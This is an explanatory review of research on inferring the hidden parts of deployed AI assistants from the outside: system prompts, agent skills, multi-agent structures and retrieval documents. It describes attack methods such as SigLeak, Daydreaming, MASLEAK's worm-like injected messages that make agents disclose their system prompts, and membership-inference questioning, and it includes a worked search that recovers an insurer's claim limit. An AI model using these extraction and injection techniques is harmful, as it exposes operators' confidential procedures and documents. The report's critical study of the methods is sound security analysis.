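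The copied marketplace prompts reproduced tone better than content. When GPT-4 rated their outputs on a scale of 1 to 10, they scored about 9.2 for tone and about 7.2 for accuracy. Tone may be easy to copy, since even the weaker methods scored 8.1 or more for it on the GPT-4 prompts. The researchers tested each copy on only two inputs, with three outputs for each. A rule that applies to one customer in fifty would probably not come up in such a test, so a copy could score well without it.

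The researchers did find one hidden condition in Math, an educational application with over a million conversations. In calculator mode, entering the number 4 triggered a story told in ASCII art, a joke that the application's public description didn't mention. They came across it while reconstructing the prompt, and the developers confirmed that the reconstruction was right. Output2prompt did not recover the joke. These methods can sometimes find a conditional rule, but one success does not show how often.

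### What a similarity score can miss

Nearly all these results depend on embedding scores, which are hard to interpret, partly because the scale changes with the embedding model. Li and Klabjan scored the same set of reconstructions at 90.1 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71.2 with another. Rankings seem more stable than absolute scores. When Yang, Li and colleagues substituted other embedding models, the methods stayed in broadly the same order.

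A reconstruction can also score highly while losing much of the prompt's detail. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tried output2prompt on longer prompts, averaging 433 tokens. The reconstructions averaged only 204 tokens, yet their similarity score was 97.4, against 97.8 for prompts of the usual length. The team took this as a sign that the method captures the essence of a prompt whatever its length. That seems fair, but it also means that the score barely reflects whatever the reconstructions left out. In a business's prompt for a claims assistant, the confidential part is the detail, since the essence is often public knowledge.

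Text similarity is also a poor predictor of whether two prompts will produce similar outputs. On a set of prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, output2prompt's reconstructions scored 84.2 for similarity to the originals, but GPT-4o judged only 43.8% of them likely to produce similar outputs. On a set of role-playing prompts, further training raised the similarity score from 83.9 to 92.0, while the share that GPT-4o judged alike fell from 77.2% to 54.5%. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to errors by GPT-4o, which sometimes rejected pairs that were nearly the same. If they are right, neither measure reliably shows whether a reconstruction works.

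The problem would be most serious for numbers. Suppose the insurer's prompt sends claims above £2,400 to staff, but a reconstruction has £4,200. The two texts would differ only in that figure, so an embedding score would probably be almost perfect. Someone who relied on the reconstruction to keep a claim below the limit would still get it badly wrong. This is an argument and not a finding, because none of these studies tested how much changing a single figure would move the score. They also did not score the recovery of figures separately, so their averages don't show how accurately the reconstructions recovered the facts that an insurer would most want to protect.

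### Old models and simple applications

Most of the experiments used models that are several generations old. Output2prompt and Reverse Prompt Engineering mainly used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the commercial prompts ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the cloning study used GPT-4o and Qwen-Plus. Suhail and colleagues targeted a more recent but tiny model.

Newer models probably make the outline of a prompt easier to recover. They are better at protecting their instructions and might decline to describe themselves in much detail, but a model that follows its instructions more faithfully should also show their effects more clearly. Suhail and colleagues found the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, which is trained to follow instructions, much easier to invert than the basic version, with exact-match scores of 64.8% and 35.1%. Outsiders also have better tools for guessing. The success rate on marketplace prompts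 may have been higher for GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was also doing the guessing. Nobody has repeated these tests on the models that businesses now rent.

The applications were also simpler than many that businesses run. The cloning method assumes one fixed system prompt. Qian and colleagues found that 334 of 1,014 GitHub projects containing system prompts used just one. The share among applications is probably higher, because some of the other projects were just collections of prompts. If software switches between prompts without telling the user, an outsider would first have to work out which prompt produced which answers. The researchers accept that cloning fails when several agents work in turn and the customer sees only the final result, and that a prompt cannot reproduce a search engine or a piece of code.

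The insurer's assistant draws on its system prompt, a manual, past chats and a skill, and a clone would not show which of these a given habit came from.

### What the insurer would reveal

An outsider who used these methods on the insurer's assistant could expect to recover its persona fairly well, including its role, tone and formality. They should also be able to recover the scope of its work, because the assistant has to tell customers what it can and can't help with. A clone would probably show that the assistant handles buildings and contents claims, declines questions about car insurance and does not give legal advice.

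An assistant's priorities should appear in its answers to semi-open questions, through the order in which it raises things and what it keeps coming back to. If it always checks that a customer is safe before asking about money, or offers a repair before a cash payment, repeated answers would show it. Qian and colleagues include steps and constraints in their list of elements but do not report how well the clones recovered each element, so the evidence for priorities is weaker than for tone.

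The studies do not show that these methods can recover the £2,400 limit, the signs that trigger a fraud check, the rates in the claims manual or the exact wording of any instruction. A clone might well tell customers that staff handle larger claims, because the real assistant does, but then give a made-up limit. To find the real limit, an outsider would need a different kind of experiment, changing one detail of a claim at a time and checking whether the decision changes.

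## Can an outsider recover working procedures and decision rules?

An outsider can often build a working copy of a hidden procedure by giving an agent ordinary tasks and studying the results. In one set of experiments, copies of procedures hidden behind three models achieved between 35.8% and 86.8% of the performance gain that the originals provided. The copies reproduced very few of the originals' exact numbers. This would matter little to a competitor who wants a working system, but a householder trying to keep a claim under the insurer's limit would need the exact figure.

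### Why agent skills are worth copying

The experiments focus on agent skills because organisations increasingly record their procedures in them. Tsai and colleagues imagine a company that investigates security alerts for other firms. Its advertisement might be one sentence long, but the skill contains rules for deciding which alerts justify waking an analyst, lists of known threats, and thresholds that engineers have adjusted over years of use.

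Customers of such a company supply the cases, since the alerts come from their own networks. They can choose which alerts to submit and see what the company decides about each one. They also know roughly what they are looking for, because the skill's name and short description are usually public.

A copied skill is also easy to use, since a rival can install it on a different agent without training anything. Skills are already traded on a small scale. *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an online marketplace, Claw Mart, that reported paying creators over $100,000 by July 2026.

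### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can learn depends on what the service displays. Tsai and colleagues define three levels of access, and each level in this table includes everything in the levels above it. The examples come from the imaginary insurer.

| Level of access | What the outsider sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The reply and any files that come with it | The assistant refers a claim to a member of staff |
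| Output and execution trace | Also the tools the agent called and what they returned | Before referring the claim, the assistant looked up the date the policy began |
| Both, plus a matched run | Also what an identical agent without the skill does with the same task | Without the skill, the agent pays the claim and never looks up the date |

An outsider who has only the final output sees the decisions and has to guess the reasons. A trace can reveal some of them. In the security example, the trace shows that the agent searched for regular signals with a window setting of 300, which is not in the final report.

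Few customers can arrange a proper matched run, but Geng and colleagues found a cheaper approximation.

### Comparing runs with and without the skill

Geng and colleagues first checked that different skills leave recognisable marks on an agent's work. They had an agent count items in a table and write the totals into the workbook, with each of three skills and with none. With no skill, the agent worked out the totals by reasoning and got them wrong. With a skill published by Anthropic, it wrote formulas and tried to recalculate them. With the second skill, it checked the finished cells, and with the third, it calculated the totals separately and typed them in as plain numbers.

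Their method, SigLeak, uses such marks to reconstruct a skill that the outsider cannot read. It needs an execution trace and a short public description of the agent's job. From the description, a language model writes six varied tasks that force the agent to make many choices, such as which tool to use, what to check and how to recover from an error. A task with one obvious route would reveal little, because an agent would probably take it with or without the skill. For the insurer, a good test might be a burst-pipe claim with a missing receipt, two conflicting dates and a repair already under way.

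The outsider has the agent do each task twice, the second time with an instruction not to use any skills. The skill is still installed, but agents of this kind decide whether to load a skill, and a user's instruction can affect that decision. This method would presumably fail on a service whose software always loads the skill.

A language model then notes the differences between the two traces for each task. A single difference could be chance, since agents rarely do a task exactly the same way twice. Geng and colleagues treat differences that recur across tasks as signatures of the skill. The language model turns the signatures into a draft skill, writes three more tasks aimed at whatever the draft leaves unclear, and revises the draft. The main experiments used two rounds of this, for 12 pairs of runs in all. Further rounds brought no lasting improvement.

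The researchers tested the copies on spreadsheets, questions about documents, web research, advanced mathematics and simulated household chores. They used four models, including GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, in three agent programs. On average, the copies raised the success rate by 6.88 percentage points compared with the same agents without a skill. The original skills raised it by about 9.0 points, so the copies provided roughly three quarters of the benefit. The gain was largest for spreadsheets, at 13.1 points. It was only 1.6 points for household chores, which the agents completed 92% of the time without a skill.

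When a language model wrote a skill from the public description alone, the success rate rose by 3.25 points, nearly half of SigLeak's gain. Summarising traces without the paired comparison gave 3.74 points. The comparison therefore seems to matter, but a competitor with a good language model could have achieved a substantial part of the gain without access to the service.

Geng and colleagues broke each skill into individual rules and used a language model to match the copies' rules with the originals'. SigLeak's copies recovered only about 20% of the original rules, compared with 13.5% for skills written from the description. Some rules evidently matter much more than others, since the copies still performed so well.

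The copies' contents were specific to their targets. In a separate test, the researchers applied SigLeak to three skills for working with scientific papers, each with a different procedure, and gave it the same description every time. Each copy resembled its own original much more than the other two. One copy scored 19.6% for overlap with its original and at most 4.2% with either of the other two originals.

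### Testing rival guesses

SigLeak requires a trace, which many services do not display. Tsai and colleagues' method, Daydreaming, can work from the final output alone. It sends only the kinds of jobs the service is meant to do, so the researchers could leave the service's defences against direct requests on throughout. Those defences rejected 251 of 252 attempts by an earlier method that asks for the skill's text.

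Daydreaming works by elimination. The outsider's own language model proposes rival guesses about the skill, then designs a task for which those guesses imply different results. If it can't find such a task, it sends nothing to the service. Otherwise it sends the task, and the service's answer shows which guess fits better. The model then uses that answer to decide what to ask next.

Suppose an outsider wants to know what makes the insurer's assistant treat a claim as doubtful. The trigger might be a recent policy or missing receipts. A claim with full receipts on a three-week-old policy would separate these guesses. If the assistant asks for extra evidence, the age of the policy is probably a trigger. If it pays at once, a recent policy is evidently not enough by itself. A claim without receipts on the same policy would not separate the guesses, because both predict a fraud check.

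The method begins with individual properties of this kind. The model proposes 14 to 18 of them from the skill's public name and description, with realistic alternatives for each, and tests up to four in one task. The outsider's own agent, with no skill installed, then does the same task. If it gives the same result, the behaviour may just reflect general competence.

To find a cut-off, the model submits a series of cases that differ only in size and looks for the point where the decision changes. To find a counting rule, it builds a small case where each possible rule gives a different total. For example, the insurer might count a storm that damages a roof and a fence as one claim or two.

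Once the model has a set of tested properties, it drafts six plans for the whole skill. All six fit what it has learned so far but differ where the evidence is incomplete. The model compares the plans in pairs, looking each time for a task that would give different results under the two plans. It sends that task to the service and has its own agents carry it out under both plans. It keeps the plan that better matches the service's result and adds anything the other plan got right before the next comparison.

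For example, one plan might add up all of a customer's claims in a month before applying the settlement limit, while another applies it to each claim separately. Two £1,500 claims in the same week would distinguish the two plans. But every task would give the same result whether the insurer wrote its rule in the instruction file or in a script, so Daydreaming doesn't use a question on that.

Finally, the model writes out each file in the winning plan and tests small variations. For example, one version might pay a claim exactly at the limit while another refers it, and a test claim for that amount would show which is correct. The model sends at most one or two new tasks per file and otherwise checks the versions against answers it already has.

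### How well the copies performed

To test the method, Tsai and colleagues hid seven published skills behind agents running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted as the outsider. It could send up to 96 tasks per skill but sent 31 to 33 on average. Each copy cost about $3.50 to $15 to produce.

The researchers then installed the copies on an agent running GLM-5.3 and gave it five new tasks, such as finding an intrusion in network records and auditing software for known flaws. They measured how often the agent completed a task and what share of each task's automatic checks it passed. Functional recovery is how far a copy moves the score from the level with no skill towards the level with the original skill.

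| Skill installed on the test agent | Checks passed | Functional recovery, by checks | Tasks completed | Functional recovery, by completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Copy made from GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% |
| Copy made from Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 71.6% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Copy made from Kimi K3 | 80.6% | 86.8% | 54.3% | 72.7% |
| Original | 84.3% | 100% | 62.9% | 100% |

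The 86.8% in the paper's abstract is the best of three results, on the more favourable of two measures. When the same skills ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the method recovered little more than a third of the benefit.

With only five tasks, the averages also depend a good deal on each one. The task of finding the intrusion accounts for about 60% of what the original skills added to the checks score. The agent completed that task in every run with the originals and in none with the copies, although the copies raised the share of checks passed from 15% to between 40% and 71%. One of the two skills for this task is a set of numerical thresholds for recognising attacks, and missing thresholds probably explain much of the failure.

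The copy made from Kimi K3 scored higher than the original on two other tasks, which raised its average. Without credit for exceeding the original, its functional recovery would drop from 86.8% to about 66%. The copy also did much worse on the checks when the researchers installed it on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GLM-5.3.

The method is not very consistent either. For a later test of defences, Tsai and colleagues made fresh copies from Claude Opus 5 with the same settings, and these passed only 39.5% of the checks, well below the score with no skill. They caution against comparing separate runs, but an outsider who tried this once could not tell whether the copy was good without testing it on tasks with known answers.

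It is also unclear how much the careful choice of tasks contributes. When the researchers removed the search for distinguishing tasks from the planning stage, the score for Claude Opus 5 fell from 76.4% to 62.6%. Copies made using 40 tasks written in advance, with no chance to adapt, passed fewer checks than Daydreaming's copies for all three models, but they completed more tasks for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

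A skill written from the public description alone passed 36.8% of the checks, which was below the no-skill level. Geng and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the tasks were different. SigLeak's copies also scored below the no-skill level in these tests. Each method did best in comparisons run by its own inventors, so it would be unwise to rank them on this evidence.

Seeing the trace seems to help a good deal. When Tsai and colleagues used one fixed set of tasks on Claude Opus 5, functional recovery by checks rose from 71.6% with the final output alone to 87.0% with the trace. Adding a matched run did not raise it further (86.0%). The paper's introduction lists the 87.0% and 86.0% figures beside the 86.8% from Kimi K3, which makes the level of access look almost irrelevant.

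### Working copies with the wrong numbers

The copies made from Claude Opus 5 regained most of the original skills' benefit on the checks, but they looked very little like the originals. Tsai and colleagues measured the resemblance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong items. The copies scored 0.018 for exact numerical constants, 0.050 for threshold branches (where a procedure does one thing above a certain value and another below it), and 0.200 each for file paths and scripts.

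The published rates imply that the copies reproduced one of the 104 constants in the originals and one of the 31 threshold branches. They also imply that the copies included only about nine constants, five of them within 1% of a true value, so the method mostly left numbers out.

A copied skill can still be useful without the numbers, because much of its value lies in knowing what to do. Instructions to recalculate a spreadsheet after editing it, or to check a claimant's earlier claims before paying, need no numbers. Where a procedure does need one, the model can fill in a sensible value, which will often be good enough. Tsai and colleagues found no clear correlation across their reconstructions between how closely a copy resembled the original and how well it performed.

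That would reassure the insurer if its only worry were a rival, which could choose its own settlement limit and might even prefer to. It is less reassuring if the worry is fraud, because a fraudster wants only the limit, and a single number may be easier to find than these scores suggest.

### Searching for the £2,400 limit

Suppose an outsider guesses that the insurer's limit is a multiple of £100, from £100 to £6,400. That leaves 64 possible limits. To find the right one, the outsider needs claims that differ only in size, because otherwise something else might explain a change in the decision.

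The first seven claims are for £900, £1,700, £2,500, £3,300, £4,100, £4,900 and £5,700. The assistant pays the two smallest and refers the other five to staff. The limit must therefore be at least £1,700 and less than £2,500, which leaves eight candidates, from £1,700 to £2,400.

The assistant pays the next seven claims, which go up in steps of £100 from £1,800 to £2,400. Since it has already referred a claim for £2,500, the limit must be £2,400.

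Fourteen claims is a lot for one household, and inventing them would be fraud. Even a plumber who handles many customers' claims would rarely see real ones so neatly spaced or so similar. The search would be much easier if the assistant said how it would handle a hypothetical claim.

Tsai and colleagues built nearly the same search into Daydreaming. It tries seven cases across a plausible range, then narrows the range once around the point where the decision changes. It accepts a result only if the decision changes no more than once as the cases get larger. If the assistant paid £900, referred £1,700 and paid £2,500, something other than size would presumably be affecting the decision, and Daydreaming would record the limit as undetermined.

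The paper doesn't explain why Daydreaming recovered so few numbers, but the design of the method suggests some reasons. It looks for at most four cut-offs in each skill, and the seven skills contained 104 constants. Many of those constants, such as a setting in a script that slightly changes an intermediate calculation, probably never affect anything a customer could see. The outsider also has to think of the right quantity to vary. Someone who never suspects that the insurer treats new policies differently will not test the age of the policy.

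Precision is another problem. The example gave a precise answer because the outsider correctly guessed that the limit was a round number no higher than £6,400. Daydreaming's instructions tell the model to search a much wider range, from at most a tenth of its best guess to at least ten times that guess.

If the best guess were £2,000, the search would run from £200 to £20,000. Seven claims evenly spaced across that range would be £3,300 apart and would place the limit between £200 and £3,500. Seven more, evenly spaced inside that gap, would show that the assistant pays about £2,260 and refers £2,675. The midpoint, roughly £2,470, is close but would count as a miss even with a 1% tolerance. A householder who relied on it and claimed £2,450 would be referred to a member of staff.

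An attacker could recover the numbers Daydreaming missed by asking more questions. It had to spread about 32 tasks over an entire skill, including its tools, file formats and order of work, while someone who wants only the settlement limit can ask about nothing else. The structural scores are probably a fair guide to how many of a skill's numbers a general copying method will recover, but they are a poor guide to the safety of one important limit that directly determines what customers receive.

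Other parts of the insurer's procedure would be harder to infer than the limit. The signs that trigger a fraud check may matter only in combination. For example, a new policy may count only when the claim is also large or the receipts are missing. The outsider would then have to vary several things together, and each answer would narrow the possibilities less.

### Systems of several agents

Some organisations divide a procedure among several agents. An insurer might have separate agents to read the claim, look up the policy, look for signs of fraud and write the reply. Customers see only the reply. An outsider may want to know how many agents there are, what each does, and which agents pass results to which. The connections could show, for instance, whether the fraud agent reports before or after the system approves a payment.

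The most complete attempt to recover all this is MASLEAK, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They generated 810 systems for work in software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents. MASLEAK spreads through a system like a computer worm. The outsider sends a message that induces each agent to add details about itself to what it has received and pass everything on, including the message. The last agent delivers the collected details to the outsider, who can count the agents by their names and see how they are connected, because each agent also records which agents it heard from.

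MASLEAK usually needed fewer than ten messages per system. When the agents ran on GPT-4o, it achieved an F1 score of 0.986 for the number of agents and scored 0.904 for the connections between them, on a scale where 1 means an identical diagram. For 72% of the agents, the recovered text contained the whole system prompt. MASLEAK recovered tools less accurately, getting 57% correct on GPT-4o and 35% on GPT-4o mini, partly because agents sometimes invented tools they did not have.

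Wang and colleagues also tested ten published applications built with CrewAI, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, which they ran on their own machines. The scores were similar, at 0.957 for the number of agents and 0.943 for the connections, although they recovered very little from one application, a screenplay writer. They got comparable results with ten applications on Coze, a commercial platform, but they had recruited people to design these because Coze hides the workings of other users' applications.

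MASLEAK is closer to verbatim extraction than to behavioural inference, since the agents report on themselves. All four models in the study date from 2024, and the newest models are much better at refusing to recite their instructions, so the scores may well overstate what the same messages would achieve today.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, rely more on inference. An agent that has read another agent's work tends to write something that depends on it, so the connections between agents should show in their texts. To get these texts, Wu and colleagues send a task with added instructions that make each agent copy the earlier agents' reasoning forward, so that all of it appears in the final answer. They don't ask the agents for their names or instructions.

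Comparing the texts directly would produce many false connections, because agents that run on the same model and work on the same task write alike even if they never communicate. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small network to separate what all the texts have in common from what is particular to each. They also use GPT-5's guesses about the most likely connections as rough training labels. If the particular parts of two texts are similar enough, they infer a connection, and they infer its direction from the order in which the texts appear.

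They tested this on systems in which software had optimised the connections between agents for general knowledge, mathematics and programming tasks. The average AUC was 0.87 and the highest was 0.99. AUC is the probability that the method gives a real connection a higher score than a pair of agents that are not connected, so guessing would score 0.5.

Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion*, repeated the second half of this attack on systems arranged as chains, trees and stars. Its best results were an F1 of over 0.87 for individual connections and over 0.94 for similarity to the true diagram. When GPT-5.4 simply read the messages and guessed, its F1 was just over 0.62. The researchers then had agents send decoy messages along connections that played no part in the real work, which cut the stronger attack's scores to 0.62 and 0.71.

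These results assume that the outsider has the messages that the agents sent one another. Cheung and colleagues justify this by noting that the messages could leak, for example if someone manipulated an agent into revealing them. A customer who sees only the final reply must first get the agents to include their working in it, as Wu and colleagues did, and a service could check its replies for that. If the insurer's last agent sent only a short letter with a decision and a sum of money, an outsider would have very little text to compare.

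## Can an outsider tell which documents an assistant consults?

An outsider who has a copy of a document can often tell whether an assistant consults it by asking detailed questions about its contents. In the best laboratory results, such tests identified about 90% of the documents in a retrieval corpus and wrongly flagged 1% of those outside it. With other models and collections, they identified as few as a quarter. An outsider without a copy can still learn facts from the corpus through ordinary questions, but will usually struggle to tell which document the facts came from.

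### How a document reaches an answer

A hidden rule shows in what an assistant decides, while a hidden document shows in the details of its answers.

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, describes retrieval in three stages. Before any customer arrives, software cuts the documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding (a list of numbers). When a question comes in, the software turns it into an embedding too, ranks the passages by how closely their numbers match, and picks the top few. Researchers usually test systems that pick three or four. Finally, the model receives those passages with the question and writes the answer.

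Many systems add steps to the search. Some first rewrite the question to correct spelling or resolve an ambiguity. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second round of ranking, in which another model compares the shortlisted passages with the question more carefully and reorders them.

Suppose a customer asks the imaginary insurer's assistant who can mend her slate roof. Without the claims manual, the model might advise her to get three quotes from qualified roofers. If the search finds the right page of the manual, the assistant might name an approved firm. The customer never sees the page, but she learns something she could not have learned from a general model. If the system used only the top four pages and this one ranked fifth, her answer would be as general as if the insurer had no manual.

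### When a document's existence is the secret

Some documents are sensitive even if outsiders learn only that they exist. A customer who learns that the insurer's corpus holds a paper on withdrawing flood cover may switch insurers before her renewal. A roofing firm's competitors would know it had won the work if they learned that the corpus held its contract. A file on a smaller insurer would suggest a takeover, which could move that company's share price.

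Some organisations connect public assistants to private document collections. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Ada Health, whose symptom checker draws on its own clinical knowledge base, and Vodafone, whose assistant SuperTOBi answers customers in several European countries. These collections may contain nothing as sensitive as a takeover file. The risk is presumably greater when someone connects a whole shared folder to an assistant without first checking the folder's contents.

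### Why false alarms matter so much

An outsider can use membership inference to test whether a particular document is in the assistant's retrieval corpus. Researchers first developed the method for training data, which leaves its trace in the model's weights instead. The test gives each document a score, and the outsider treats documents that score above a chosen threshold as present. The true positive rate is the share of documents in the corpus that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of documents outside the corpus that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

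Studies often report the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect test), which summarises a test's performance across all thresholds. A test with a high AUC can still produce too many false positives to be useful in practice.

Suppose a trade association has price lists from 1,000 repair firms. Ten of the lists are in the insurer's corpus, and the association wants to know which, since those firms are probably the approved ones. A test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag nine of the ten, but also about 50 of the other 990, so only about 15% of the flagged firms would be on file. A test with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag five of the ten and about five others. The association would miss half the approved firms, but could trust each flagged name much more.

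A false positive rate of 5% may be good enough for someone with a single document and good grounds for suspicion. If a former employee thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular draft is in the corpus, a positive result from the 90% test would raise that probability to about 95%. Studies usually test equal numbers of documents from inside and outside the corpus, so their accuracy figures apply much better to the former employee's case than to the trade association's.

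### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called the Interrogation Attack. A language model reads the outsider's copy of a document, then writes a short description of its subject and 30 yes-or-no questions about its details. Each message to the assistant contains one of the questions and the description, which helps the search find the document. Another model answers the same questions with the document in its input, to provide an answer key.

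The outsider then scores the assistant's replies. Each correct answer earns a point, and each "I don't know" loses points, because an assistant that cannot answer probably has no access to the document. To set the threshold score for deciding that a document is in the corpus, the outsider needs some similar documents that are definitely not in it.

In one of Naseh and colleagues' examples, the document is about a magnetic sensor for ball-shaped robots, and the question is whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell, which an engineer might well ask. When the researchers told GPT-4o to look out for attempts to probe a system's documents, it flagged 1.2% of their questions, compared with 63% to 100% of the messages from six earlier methods. Most of those methods gave the system unusual instructions, such as repeating its documents or filling in missing words.

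The researchers tested the method on three public collections of scientific and medical papers, using 1,000 documents inside the corpus and 1,000 outside it for each. Four small open models wrote the answers. The AUC was between 0.927 and 0.995. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method found between 26% and 91% of the documents in the corpus, depending on the model and the collection. For the trade association, that would mean between three and nine correct names mixed with about ten wrong ones.

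Most misses happened because the model gave a wrong answer even though the search had found the document. False alarms happened mainly because the model could answer from its general training or because the corpus held another document that had much the same content. The method also needs a document with enough specific detail for 30 questions, so it would do badly with a two-line memo or a page of generic advice.

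Similar documents could cause more false alarms in a company than in these experiments, because Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the outside documents from the collections before testing. An insurer may keep six versions of the same manual. Someone testing for the 2024 edition could get nearly every expected answer because the assistant has the 2026 edition. But a general model is much less likely to have learned the contents of a private manual than those of a published paper, which should reduce false alarms caused by answers the model learned in training.

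### Asking twice, with a small change

Related documents make it harder to tell whether a text is in the corpus, even when they are not near-duplicates of it. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, measured how confidently a system confirmed a quoted text. When the system retrieved one document per question, its confidence clearly separated texts that were in the corpus from texts that were not. When it retrieved four, the two groups overlapped, because the extra documents sometimes supported a text that was absent and sometimes distracted the model from one that was present.

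An outsider can reduce the influence of related documents by asking about each text twice. The outsider first quotes the text and asks whether it is right, then asks the same about a copy in which a language model has replaced about 6% of the words, mostly adjectives and adverbs, with their opposites. If the original is in the corpus, the assistant should confirm the true version and reject the altered one. If it isn't, related documents are unlikely to be detailed enough to distinguish the two versions, so the assistant should give the same reply both times. Subtracting one result from the other cancels out much of the related documents' influence.

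Gao and colleagues tested the method with three levels of access. With the most access, the outsider could see the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" and already had a sample of the corpus. In that setting, the AUC reached 0.974 with one model. When the outsider saw only the reply, as a customer does, accuracy averaged 69% on a collection of doctor-patient conversations and 68% on a collection of COVID papers, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also loaded the medical conversations into their own installations of Dify and MaxKB, two products for building assistants, and got 62% of cases right on Dify and 74% on MaxKB.

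Results like these would be almost useless to the trade association. The plain yes-or-no version also has no threshold to adjust, so the outsider cannot reduce false alarms by accepting more misses.

The method depends on the question reaching the model word for word. When Gao and colleagues had the system paraphrase questions first, the AUC on the medical conversations fell from 0.753 to 0.560. Reducing the retrieved documents to bare statements of fact, such as who has which illness, lowered it to 0.518. But when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the attack on a newer model, Phi-4, paraphrasing hardly affected the attack. The result may depend on whether the paraphrase keeps the altered words.

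### Five open questions

Nguyen and colleagues tried to get more information from each question. They had a language model read the outsider's copy of the document and write five open questions about its beginning, middle and end. An assistant asked how the insurer will decide which homes lose flood cover might mention half a dozen details that the outsider can check, whereas a yes-or-no question produces one.

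Software splits each answer into sentences. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text follows logically from another, then compares each sentence with the document. A question earns a point if at least one sentence of the answer follows from the document, and loses a point if the assistant says it doesn't know.

Measuring entailment avoids two mistakes that a simple comparison of wording or subject can make. If a document says that patients received 500 mg twice a day and an answer gives the dose as 1 g a day, the comparison can miss that they agree. It can also match an answer to a document when the answer contains nothing from it. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence saying that the available excerpts lacked the necessary detail scored 0.72 for similarity to the document, above the threshold for a match, but only 0.24 for entailment.

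Nguyen and colleagues used the same three collections and four models as Naseh and colleagues, and ran the older methods on them too.

| Test | Questions per document | AUC | Share of corpus documents found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrogation Attack, as Naseh and colleagues ran it | 30 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 26% to 91% |
| Interrogation Attack, as Nguyen and colleagues ran it | 5 | 0.627 to 0.930 | 0% to 10% |
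| DCMI, as Nguyen and colleagues ran it | 2 | 0.551 to 0.941 | No adjustable threshold |
| Five open questions | 5 | 0.757 to 0.991 | 31% to 91% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe the Interrogation Attack's failure at low false positive rates as critical, but it is mostly a result of cutting the attack to five questions. An assistant that guessed at random would get five yes-or-no questions right about 3% of the time, so even requiring a perfect score could not keep false alarms down to 1%. With its full 30 questions, the Interrogation Attack had a higher AUC than the new method in all 12 combinations of model and collection, although the new method found more documents at the 1% rate in five of them. The comparison is rough because the two teams' systems differed in other ways, including how they searched, but it suggests that the new method's main advantage is that it needs fewer questions.

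Two further experiments support the explanation of why the method works. When the researchers replaced the specific questions with general ones on the same topic, the AUC fell by between 0.11 and 0.21. When they turned retrieval off, the AUC fell to about 0.5 on all three collections, so the difference in scores must have come from the retrieved documents.

The outsider still needs some documents whose status is already known to choose a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues chose theirs using a separate set of such documents, which a real outsider might find hard to assemble.

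Blocking such questions would be difficult. A detector built on GPT-4 flagged about 6% of the five-question messages on two collections and 26% on the third. Mirabel, a tool that looks for questions unusually close to a single document, caught 45% to 99% of them, but it also flagged 52% to 88% of ordinary questions.

### Who would have a copy?

All three tests require the outsider to already have the document. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation* that this makes membership inference highly impractical against private collections, since an outsider rarely has an exact copy of a confidential document.

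The objection is fair for the takeover file, but some people do have copies of other documents. A roofing firm has its own contract, and a former employee may have kept a manual. An author might want to know whether a company's assistant uses her book without permission. A journalist could use the test to help show that a leaked draft is genuine, because a forger's invented details would be unlikely to appear in the assistant's answers.

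An outsider could also guess what a document says. Suppose a broker suspects that the insurer plans to stop covering homes on flood plains. She could write down what such a plan would probably say and ask the assistant about the details. The Interrogation Attack and the five-question method rely on a document's facts rather than its exact wording, so a good guess might work, though neither team tested this. DCMI would probably fail because it quotes the text itself. The vaguer her guess, the closer this comes to asking the assistant what the insurer plans to do.

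### Separating private knowledge from general knowledge

An outsider who has no copy of the documents has to learn from whatever the assistant reveals. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that, when someone asks about the common side effects of radiation therapy, includes details from an identifiable patient's records. The person asking did nothing improper and might not realise that part of the answer was private, because it would read much like the rest.

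Chen and colleagues' method picks out the private part of the assistant's answer by comparing it with a general model's answer to the same question. The outsider splits both answers into sentences. For each of the assistant's sentences, software finds the closest sentence in the general model's answer and scores their similarity. It then lowers the score if the two sentences contradict each other and raises it if one follows from the other. This adjustment matters for pairs such as "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe", which share nearly all their words. A low score suggests that the sentence came from the corpus, and a small neural network makes the final decision.

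A broker could use the same idea without software. If she asks the insurer's assistant and a general chatbot about repairs after a burst pipe, both will probably tell her to turn off the water and take photographs. If only the insurer's assistant adds that drying must begin within 48 hours and that a particular firm will do it, those details probably come from the insurer's manual.

The researchers tested the method on three collections, with 30 questions for each. It identified 93% of the sentences that came from a collection of medical conversations, 92% for emails from the energy company Enron, and 83% for a mixed collection that included law, finance and healthcare. GPT-4o, asked to compare the two answers without special training, identified between 60% and 65%. These percentages cover only sentences in the assistant's answers, so they do not measure how much of each collection the questions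 revealed.

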